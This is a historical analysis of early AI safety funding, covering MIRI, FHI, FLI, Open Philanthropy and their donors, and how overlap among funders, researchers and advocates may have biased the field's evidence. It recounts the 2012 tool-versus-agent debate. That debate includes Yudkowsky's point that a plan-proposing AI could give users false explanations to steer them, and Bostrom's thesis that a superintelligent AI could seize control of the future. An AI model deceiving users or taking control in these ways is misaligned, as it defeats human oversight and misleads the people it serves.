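# Funders, Researchers and Advocates in Early AI Safety: How Their Overlap Affected the Evidence

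## The people, the money and the ways overlap can distort research

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Between about 2000 and 2019, the field dealt mainly with future systems far more capable than any that then existed, and with existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. A loose network of donors, institutes and writers, many of them in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, built the field almost from nothing in those years. The same people often paid for the research, carried it out and campaigned on its conclusions.

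Funders decide which work gets money, researchers produce findings, and advocates try to persuade the public, governments or other scientists to act on those findings. When different people do these jobs, each can check the others. A funder can turn down a weak proposal, and a researcher can publish a result that embarrasses a campaign. When one circle of friends and colleagues does all three jobs, those checks depend on their willingness to turn down or contradict each other.

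### Who did what

The oldest of the main organizations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. The founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a system might not share human values, and the institute changed course. MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, while *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's survey of the field's philanthropy, dates it to 2005. From then on, the institute did both research and outreach. Yudkowsky's blog posts led to the community site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit.

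The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School. (Campos and Schiff wrongly give 2003.) Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, writes in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the institute gave less priority to academic rewards than to field-building and "a form of advocacy". Field-building means paying for posts, fellowships, conferences and outreach to create a research field.

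Nine years later, five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that campaigns and makes grants on risks from technology. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel among the early field's key funders, so Tallinn sat on FLI's board while funding other organizations.

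Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the field's largest funder from 2016. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *Giving in the Light of Reason*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, recounts how Open Philanthropy grew out of their foundation's partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose board Tuna joined in 2011. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy. He and many of his staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of the researchers they funded were also involved in the movement.

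| Body | Active | Roles | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | from 2000 | Researcher, advocate | Budget of $1.75 million in 2016 |
| FHI | 2005–2024 | Researcher, advocate | About £4.2 million from its main donors to 2016, then £14.9 million from Open Philanthropy, much of it unspent |
| FLI | from 2014 | Advocate, funder | Spending of about $10.7 million, 2014–2019 |
| Open Philanthropy | AI grants from 2015 | Funder, and advocate through field-building | About $330 million in AI risk grants by 2023 |

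These figures can't be added into a total because they measure different things. FHI's are income, from Sandberg's account; FLI's are spending, from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*; and Open Philanthropy's are grants, from Campos and Schiff. Adding them would also count some dollars twice, because money passed between the organizations. Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into FLI's 2015 grant competition, in which FHI researchers won $1.8 million, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

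AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's cumulative total of $330 million by 2023 was about 28 times the field's spending in those three years combined.

### Financial and intellectual interests

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could bias someone's judgment, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one when prescribing that company's drug, even if every prescription is correct. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore does not imply that they did anything wrong.

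Shares, salaries, fees and grants are financial interests, and they are comparatively easy to list on a form. An intellectual interest is a stake in a conclusion that comes from belief, reputation or friendship. Someone who has argued for ten years that advanced AI will be hard to control will be embarrassed if it proves easy. A grant officer whose friends run an institute will find it awkward to call the institute's work poor. Such interests existed throughout the network, and they overlapped with financial ones. A researcher whose salary depends on donors' fear of AI could lose income as well as reputation if that fear proved unfounded.

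A donor who fears AI has different incentives from a tobacco company that pays for studies of smoking, the standard example of corrupted research. The company profits when people believe cigarettes are harmless, whether or not the belief is true. If the danger from AI is unreal, the donor has wasted the money and would have been better off finding out early. That gives the donor a motive to want the truth, and makes it much less likely that anyone would deliberately suppress a reassuring result.

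Sincerity protects less against unintended errors than against dishonesty. Sincere donors can read an alarming argument less skeptically than a reassuring one, and hire people who find the alarming one persuasive. They may not notice this bias because they are looking for dishonesty, and there is none.

The contrast with tobacco also assumes that donors had nothing to gain from AI, but some did. Thiel was MIRI's lead donor when, according to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and he became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, which set out to build AI with general human-level abilities. It is hard to say how such a stake would bias a donor. An investor might want less alarm about AI because alarm invites regulation. He might also want more, because a technology dangerous enough to end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a fortune,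 and because fear of careless developers sends talent and money to companies known for being careful. Thiel's investment therefore does not show that MIRI's conclusions leaned in any particular direction, but it does rule out the simple defence that the network's donors could only lose by being wrong.

### How overlap can mislead without dishonesty

An epistemic harm is a loss in how reliably a field finds and corrects its errors. Research on AI catastrophe is poorly equipped to withstand such a loss. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction can happen only once, so there are few or no past cases to learn from, whereas environmental groups can track wildlife diversity, water quality or carbon dioxide to see whether their efforts are working. Donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore have to rely on what informed people think. Overlap can distort their picture of informed opinion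 in at least three ways.

Correlated evidence is the name for several endorsements that trace back to one source and so count for less than they seem to. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. One starts with the prior odds of a claim and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is the number of times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a claim with prior odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. Five experts endorse it, and each endorsement carries a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five reached their views independently, the ratios multiply:

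1/20 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/20, which is odds of about 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

If all five rest on one source, a single ratio applies:

1/20 × 3 = 3/20, a probability of about 13%.

Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose four of the experts took the idea from the fifth but checked it for themselves, and each check has a ratio of 1.3. The combined ratio is then 3 × 1.3⁴, about 8.6, and the probability is 30%. The checks raise the probability, but by much less than four independent discoveries would.

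Many of the network's endorsements were linked in this way. According to Campos and Schiff, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide readership, drew largely on ideas that had emerged among members of MIRI and FHI after more than a decade of conversation on mailing lists. MIRI's agreement with the book is therefore little further evidence for its claims. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported that when Musk gave FLI the money that January, he pointed to "all these leading AI researchers" who had signed an open letter on safety. That letter had come out of FLI's own conference. Many of the signatories had no tie to the network, so the letter carried some weight as evidence, but Musk's agreement with it added hardly any.

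In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), writing from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a sister institute of FHI, treated AI researchers and campaigners as an "epistemic community". This is political science's term for experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of validity and a policy project. On the account he follows, cohesion is one of the conditions for such a community to succeed in influencing governments. But the more a community shares its sources and standards, the less an outsider can learn from its agreement.

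A selection effect is a shift in a field's average opinion caused by who receives funding, or who ends up in a sample, rather than by anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are convinced that advanced AI threatens humanity, and a funder gives grants to half of them and a tenth of the rest. The field now has 10 convinced and 8 unconvinced researchers, so the convinced share has risen from 20% to 56%. Because the convinced were five times as likely to get money, the ratio of convinced to unconvinced researchers rose fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4. If the funder renews grants by the same rule, the ratio rises to 25:4, and 86% of those who remain are convinced.

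No one in this example has lied or done bad work. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that companies sponsoring medical research can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual in it. This can happen under two ordinary conditions, that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards merit. The sponsor can choose to fund researchers whose methods suit it. Those researchers can then produce more results because they have more money, and a system that rewards results favours them. The model concerns firms with a product to sell. Applying it to donors who believe in their cause takes a further inference, but a small one, because the mechanism requires only a funder with a preference, whatever the motive.

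Open Philanthropy was candid about considering values when it gave FLI general support. Its *Future of Life Institute General Support* cites the "network, ability to execute, and values" that the charity had shown in organising its conference. This is normal, since a funder that wants work on a problem will mostly pay people who think the problem is worth their time, as cancer charities do. But it is a mistake to poll the people who got the money and report the result as what experts believe.

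The remaining mechanism is the chilling effect, in which people withhold criticism for fear of losing money, work or friends. This can happen without threats, because a critic only has to expect trouble. That expectation comes easily in a field with two institutes or one dominant funder, where critics have few other places to go. If half of the 8 unconvinced grant-holders in the example above keep their doubts to themselves, an outsider hears from 10 people who think the danger is real and 4 who don't. The convinced make up 71% of those speaking, although they were only 20% of the profession at the start. The outsider's error grows further if they treat the 10 as independent witnesses.

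The chilling effect is the hardest of the three mechanisms to document, because people who keep quiet leave few records. Campos and Schiff relay a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and a recent study of co-authorship lends it some support. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Dissent becomes risky in separate social worlds like these, but the figure is not evidence that researchers are afraid to dissent, since specialists in every field write mostly with each other. AI safety researchers also disagree openly among themselves. Campos and Schiff describe long disputes over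 whether AI companies with a safety mission do more good than harm and over how hard the technical problem is. However, these disputes are mostly about what to do. The researchers share the belief that the danger is real and pressing, and silence or reliance on a shared source would do the most damage to the evidence for that belief.

### The case for overlap

Defenders of the network argue that when almost nobody else cares about a problem, the few who do have to fund the work, do it and persuade others to join. AI Impacts found that FHI and MIRI did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. That sum would hardly have supported a separate funding agency and independent reviewers, and anyone competent to review the work was likely to be a colleague or a friend. Sandberg adds that ordinary academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline,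 and that FHI had none of these at the start.

The 2014 figure deserves some caution. It came from inside the network, in a post first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. It counted only projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out, so it left out mainstream computer scientists who were working on ways to verify and control software. The claim that "almost nobody else" was working on the problem therefore applies only to the problem as the network framed it.

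By Sandberg's figures, FHI got 60% of its money up to 2016 from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to understand the risks in its own industry's models, and only 20% from private donors. The school's founder, James Martin, championed FHI in person, so he too was both a funder and an advocate, but neither he nor Amlin belonged to a circle that had formed around AI. Money from outside such circles was therefore available, but it came with conditions. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. One staff member complained at the time that chasing academic grants pulled the institute away from the problems it thought important. FHI had to choose between outside money and its own agenda, so the overlap can fairly be called unavoidable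 only if one accepts that the agenda was worth pursuing.

AI safety also became less neglected over time. By 2016 AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. From about then, a funder could have paid outside reviewers or sceptics, so any later overlap has to be defended on grounds other than necessity.

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued for what he called hits-based giving. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so he thought a funder should be willing to back many projects that fail for the sake of a few enormous successes. He argued that the best opportunities will often look bad to most people, because otherwise someone would already have funded them. The few people who see their merit are likely to share the funder's outlook, and some will be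 the funder's friends. Karnofsky wrote that he lived in the same house as people with similar interests. He argued that a rule keeping his friends from advising him or seeking grants would shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

He wrote that relationships of this sort bring "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective", and he listed precautions: telling decision-makers about connections, looking hard for counter-arguments, having key staff master the issues themselves, asking how friendships might be distorting the picture, and consulting colleagues without such ties. Outsiders cannot see whether these internal precautions work. The public safeguard was relationship disclosure, a published statement of the personal or professional ties between a funder's staff and a grantee, but Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships in August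 2017.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimated 10% chance of success. Expected value depends on that probability, and for a speculative project the funder gets it from the judgement of trusted people. If a closed circle has convinced itself that the chance is 10% when it is really 2%, the grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth as many as the safe alternative. Overlap can therefore distort the estimate that is supposed to justify the overlap. Karnofsky's case holds if like-minded friends find good projects at a high enough rate, compared with strangers, to make up for the inflated estimates. The only test of that is a track record, which takes decades to build.

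A biased process can still reach a true conclusion, so none of this bears directly on whether advanced AI is dangerous. In the example of the five experts, learning that they all relied on one source lowers the probability from 92% to 13%, which is still above the initial 5%. If the experts would have endorsed the claim whatever the facts, their endorsements would provide no evidence, and the probability would return to 5%. To lower it further, a critic would need an argument about AI, or a reason to think that better evidence would exist by now if the claim were true.

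## The Singularity Institute and its donors, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute, which took the name MIRI in 2013, began by trying to build the technology it later warned about. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Flare, a programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI, among the institute's first projects. Yudkowsky abandoned Flare after deciding it solved the wrong problem.

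His worry about the goals of such a system came early. In 2016, Open Philanthropy staff knew of in-depth writing by the institute from as early as 2001 on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Campos and Schiff date the institute's change of course to 2005, but that year fits better as the point when it began taking the worry to outsiders. That year Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the institute gave talks at Stanford and elsewhere. It never dropped its plan to build an advanced AI. As late as 2011, staff hoped to assemble a team to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals were compatible with human welfare, before anyone built an unfriendly one.

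### Outreach and income

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who co-founded the institute with Yudkowsky, were also among its first donors. The institute operated on little money. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader, reviewed its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and found that it had about $32,450 in hand at the start of 2005.

Larger donors arrived in 2006. Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, moved the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area, recruited Thiel as a donor and started the Singularity Summit. The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event earned a surplus. Reinhart valued it partly because it "plants seeds for future fund raising".

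Yudkowsky's writing was the other main form of outreach. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of essays, the Sequences, for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong, which the institute founded in 2009. Most were about how to reason well, and they drew in readers who had no prior interest in AI. The institute also brought in visiting fellows for a few months at a time. Its staff listed "evangelism" among their main activities when Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them for GiveWell. They also told him that the fellows program, which cost about $15,000 a month, had almost paid for itself in donations.

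The institute took in $631,794 in 2009. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives a breakdown for the next three years:

| Year | Total income | Donations | Program income | Sales of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | None |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | None |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 |

Up to 2009 all the program income came from the Summit, which the institute sold to Singularity University after the 2012 event.

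A few people gave much of the money. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, together most of that year's donations. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36% to 50% of the total. But these were rough estimates, and the filing for 2010 shows a higher income. If Thiel's whole $250,000 arrived in 2010, it was 27% of income and 33% of donations, still enough that losing him would have forced cuts.

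### Donors who also invested in DeepMind

The institute's link to Thiel soon helped to finance DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the company's founders. DeepMind started in 2010, and Campos and Schiff call it the first company with the stated mission of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Tallinn also invested early, and SCAI's conference biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists him as a former investor director of the company.

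In a conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the dangers of superhuman AI to his attention. Fortune (2020) reported instead that investing in DeepMind first made him fear it. Tallinn's own account deserves more trust because it is first-hand and nine years older. By that account, the institute's outreach persuaded someone who then became one of its largest donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,631,447 from Tallinn and $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, though these are lifetime totals that extend past 2012.

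The introduction was in tension with the institute's caution. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky suggested that it prove its abilities by developing something commercially useful, such as translation software. The staff were reluctant because they thought knowledge that helped people build AGI in general could be dangerous. Yet Yudkowsky had helped a company that aimed to build AGI find its first investor. He could reasonably have thought that if somebody was going to try, it should be people who had heard the warnings. Two of the institute's main backers now had a financial interest in the success of advanced AI, which they also feared.

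### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky had known supporters of the institute since 2007. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. In 2012 he explained his reasons at length in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which he published only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

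Karnofsky's main technical objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. In his scheme, both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, shows the user the best route and leaves the driving to the user. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always have the software display the action instead of carrying it out. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this and that AGI probably would too. He thought people could then use a tool-like AGI to work out how to make an agent safe, and run experiments along the way.

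The institute was preparing to build an agent with Friendly goals. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such a system above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had first checked the safety argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would make extinction more likely.

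Tallinn had already answered part of this argument in 2011. He argued that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by connecting a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next action and then performed it. Karnofsky replied that in such a world he would worry more about a person using the tool to seize power, and that research on Friendliness would hardly help with that.

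Karnofsky also criticized the institute's lack of endorsements. He thought that an institute with good arguments for such enormous claims should have persuaded more impressive people. In the 2011 interview, the staff had offered Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest names. Both were donors, and Tallinn had learned of the problem from the institute, so his agreement was not independent evidence. It still had some value because he had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and found nobody. Thiel's support was harder to interpret. Karnofsky could find no public statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil endorsed the institute's specific views, and he gathered from their Summit talks that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general.

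Karnofsky also complained that the institute got little feedback on its performance. It had set few goals that it could clearly fail to meet, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers. Its supporters credited it with unusual rationality, but he saw no achievements that demonstrated this. He suspected that it chose staff and advisers who already shared its preconceptions. He also cited a theft of $118,803 in 2009, 22% of that year's budget, which he considered a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

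Many supporters told him that none of this mattered, because with the whole future at stake even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", a term that came from the institute. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises something astronomically good in return. If he promises to save 10¹⁵ lives and the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation. He can always name a larger number, so anyone who accepts the reasoning can be talked into nearly anything. The institute's staff agreed that the argument was bad, but maintained that their chance of making a difference was not tiny. Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, however, that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument. Some donors were therefore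 probably giving for a reason that the institute considered invalid.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become executive director, read a draft of the critique. He told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favor.

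In his reply, Yudkowsky accepted little of the tool argument. He thought designing a safe tool would require much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. A system that proposes plans needs a model of the world, a way of searching for plans and a measure of how good an answer is, and each of these can go wrong. If the measure is how pleased the user is with the outcome, for example, the system may score well by giving a false explanation that leads the user to act as it recommends. Users could not always catch this, because nobody can tell just by looking at a proposed DNA sequence whether it will produce a protein that cures cancer.

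He also denied that most software waits for permission to act. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than a human could approve them. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more profitable than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

To explain why the institute had never discussed the idea properly, Yudkowsky said that tools had not been the obvious solution to other thinkers either. He named AI pioneers, science fiction writers and current developers, including DeepMind's Hassabis. The pioneers and writers were reasonable evidence for his point, since they had reached their views without the institute's help. Hassabis was weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky had introduced him to the institute's main donor.

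Muehlhauser conceded much more about the organization. He accepted that it lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them, though he noted that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He agreed that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He also said the institute had mostly built a movement instead of doing research, because it lacked the supporters and money to form a research team.

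In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled phoning the institute's advisers after he was appointed executive director. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. By the time he wrote the comment, the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly, but it still had no outside audit. When a reader raised this under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, the reply was that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare its accounts for an audit and needed donations to pay for it.

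### What the overlap cost

By 2012 the institute's readers, recruits and donors were largely the same people. Three people who co-wrote papers with its staff and fellows in 2009 share their names with donors on MIRI's list, who gave between about $20,000 and $55,000 each. Reinhart had promised the institute a donation before he examined its tax filings, and he disclosed this. His review was careful enough to catch a $70,179 discrepancy in the 2006 accounts, which he traced to an apparent reporting error. Someone who found the institute's ideas unconvincing would have been unlikely to spend the time on such a review. Reinhart then decided to give more than he had pledged, and MIRI's list now credits him with $50,050.

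Donors who already believe in a cause are slow to punish bad management. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said it had survived until Muehlhauser arrived because the funding was there anyway. Income rose every year from 2009 to 2012, a period that included both the theft and the critique, and donations in 2012 were 51% higher than in 2011. The annual figures don't separate gifts made before the critique from those made after it, and some donors may have been rewarding the reforms. Either way, donors' loyalty kept the institute running and let it put off basic reforms for years.

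Many LessWrong readers praised Karnofsky's post, however, and one wrote that he was the kind of person the institute desperately needed to hire. Karnofsky was free to be blunt because GiveWell did not depend on the institute for money. But he was not a complete outsider. Cari Tuna, who would soon fund much of the field, commented on his draft, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had also joined the 2011 conversation with Tallinn, where he doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to whatever people eventually built.

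In the institute's defense, hardly anyone else was available to do the work or to judge it. Tallinn knew of only two to five comparable groups in 2011. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the institute's research but credited it with describing the value alignment problem in detail when very few others paid the problem much attention. Karnofsky had stayed out of the technical debate for years because he assumed that better-qualified people must exist. The institute may have made such people harder to find. Open Philanthropy believed that the institute's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

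A shortage of experts on AI risk does not excuse the state of the institute's accounts, because a bookkeeper doesn't need to know anything about AI. It partly excuses the gaps in the institute's argument, but computer scientists with no interest in catastrophe could still have asked why an advanced AI had to be an agent rather than a tool. Friends of Karnofsky's in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. The institute did not answer the question at length until 2012, twelve years after its founding, when a charity evaluator pressed it. Until then, its donors had been taking a central premise largely on trust. The institute was not necessarily wrong, and Karnofsky later gave up much of his tool argument.

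## A book, a conference and a funder's change of mind, 2012 to 2016

In 2012 Karnofsky counted the Singularity Institute's lack of expert endorsements as strong evidence against its arguments. By early 2015 he had decided this was a mistake, and in 2016 he made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy. Between 2012 and 2016, the subject gained respectability through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a conference in Puerto Rico and a $7 million grant competition. People in the network wrote the book, organized the conference and ran the competition, but many of the scientists who responded were from outside it.

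### *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans could gain control over the future, and that people need to learn how to give such a system acceptable goals before anyone builds one.

Bostrom had worked on these ideas with colleagues at FHI and MIRI. His *CV* lists a 2013 article, "Why we need Friendly AI", written with Muehlhauser of MIRI, and papers from 2012 and 2014 with Carl Shulman, one of the first people to try to interest Karnofsky in AI risk. In 2012 he also wrote a paper with two FHI colleagues on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, which are similar to Karnofsky's tools. The book prominently features Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

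FHI still got most of its income from the Oxford Martin School, so donors worried about AI did not pay for most of this work.

Some of the publicity began before the book came out. In May, the University of Cambridge (2014) announced that Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He, Hawking and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had founded with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees.

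### Puerto Rico and the open letter

FLI held its conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organizational support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also lists itself as an organizer. Tallinn had co-founded FLI and CSER, and he also gave money to FHI and MIRI, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). He had therefore helped to finance all four institutes that supplied the network's contingent.

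The scientific organizing committee had eleven members, and at least six had ties to the network. Tegmark had co-founded FLI, Russell and Murray Shanahan advised CSER, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind with early money from Thiel and Tallinn. The other members included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

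The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, of whom 19, or 24%, had founded or worked for FHI, MIRI, FLI or CSER. The others included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The network was a minority at its own conference, but it dominated the session closest to its concerns, on an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves itself. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, another CSER adviser, gave three of the four talks, and Yudkowsky, Legg and Shanahan took three of the four places on the panel.

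FLI kept journalists out and did not let anyone share a participant's remarks without permission. This probably helped skeptics speak freely, but it also meant outsiders could not check what objections they raised.

Afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) posted the text, and Belfield puts the eventual number above 8,000. The early signatories listed in CSER's post, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, include Dietterich, Horvitz and Norvig, but also Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Tegmark and all three founders of CSER. Musk also signed the letter, and he cited it when he gave FLI $10 million that month.

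The letter was worded broadly enough that a researcher could sign it while believing human-level AI was a century away. A longer list of research priorities accompanied the letter. According to a bibliography at Syracuse University, Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote the list, so two of the three came from the network's institutes and the third advised CSER.

Musk's gift was about three times AI Impacts' estimate of the whole field's spending in 2015. It also made the Future of Life Institute (FLI) heavily dependent on him. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 103 donations that year and only four donors who gave $5,000 or more.

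### The grant competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for research projects and up to $1.5 million for a center on AI policy. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable. It told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the usual government and corporate sources.

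Applicants sent short proposals by March 1, and FLI's panel screened them. The finalists submitted full proposals by May 17. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them. FLI chose the judges but left the scientific ranking to them. This was a stronger safeguard than any the Singularity Institute's donors had used, but it depended on whom FLI picked, and some applicants told Open Philanthropy's advisers that they were worried about the panel's composition.

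Nearly 300 applicants competed for funding and 37 won. The winners listed in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, include many mainstream academics. Dietterich proposed to study how an AI system can act cautiously when it meets something its designers did not anticipate. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former AAAI president, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people, and Alex Aiken planned to build software that comes with formal proofs of its own correctness.

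People and projects in the network also won about $2.3 million, or a third of the total. FHI researchers received $1.8 million of this, including $1.5 million for Bostrom, who won the only center grant. His grant was the maximum allowed and about a fifth of all the money. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein won $250,000. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and has close ties to MIRI, won $111,757, and SPARC, a summer program that CFAR ran, won $88,050. AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by the MIRI researcher Katja Grace, received $49,310, as Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts*. At least eleven of the winners, including Dietterich and Russell, had been on the list of participants in Puerto Rico.

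These shares do not prove favoritism, because few people had worked on the subject before, and those who had were likely to write the most relevant proposals. A fair test would compare success rates for applicants inside and outside the network, but FLI did not publish the rejected proposals. Two-thirds of the money went to people outside the network's main institutes, many of whom had never had a grant for safety research. This widened the range of opinion in the field, at least for the three years the grants lasted.

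### Open Philanthropy's part in the competition

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start so that it could add money. Its program officer Howie Lempel and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, read the first-round applications. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its final contribution of $1,186,000 paid for roughly the last eight of the 37 projects.

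Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records its impression that the ten would not have advanced without his support. Before the funder had committed its money, its adviser had probably changed which projects the panel considered. But Amodei knew the technical subject well, and the panel still turned down at least four of the ten.

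Several other people had more than one role in these events:

| Person | Puerto Rico | Competition | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Helped pay for it, spoke | Co-founder of FLI, which ran it | Consulted in 2011 |
| Nick Bostrom | Spoke | Won $1.5 million | Consulted in May 2015 |
| Stuart Russell | Helped organize it, spoke | Won a grant | Consulted in February 2014 |
| Daniel Dewey | Attended, co-wrote the research priorities | Helped run it | Surveyed the field in 2015, then became AI program officer |
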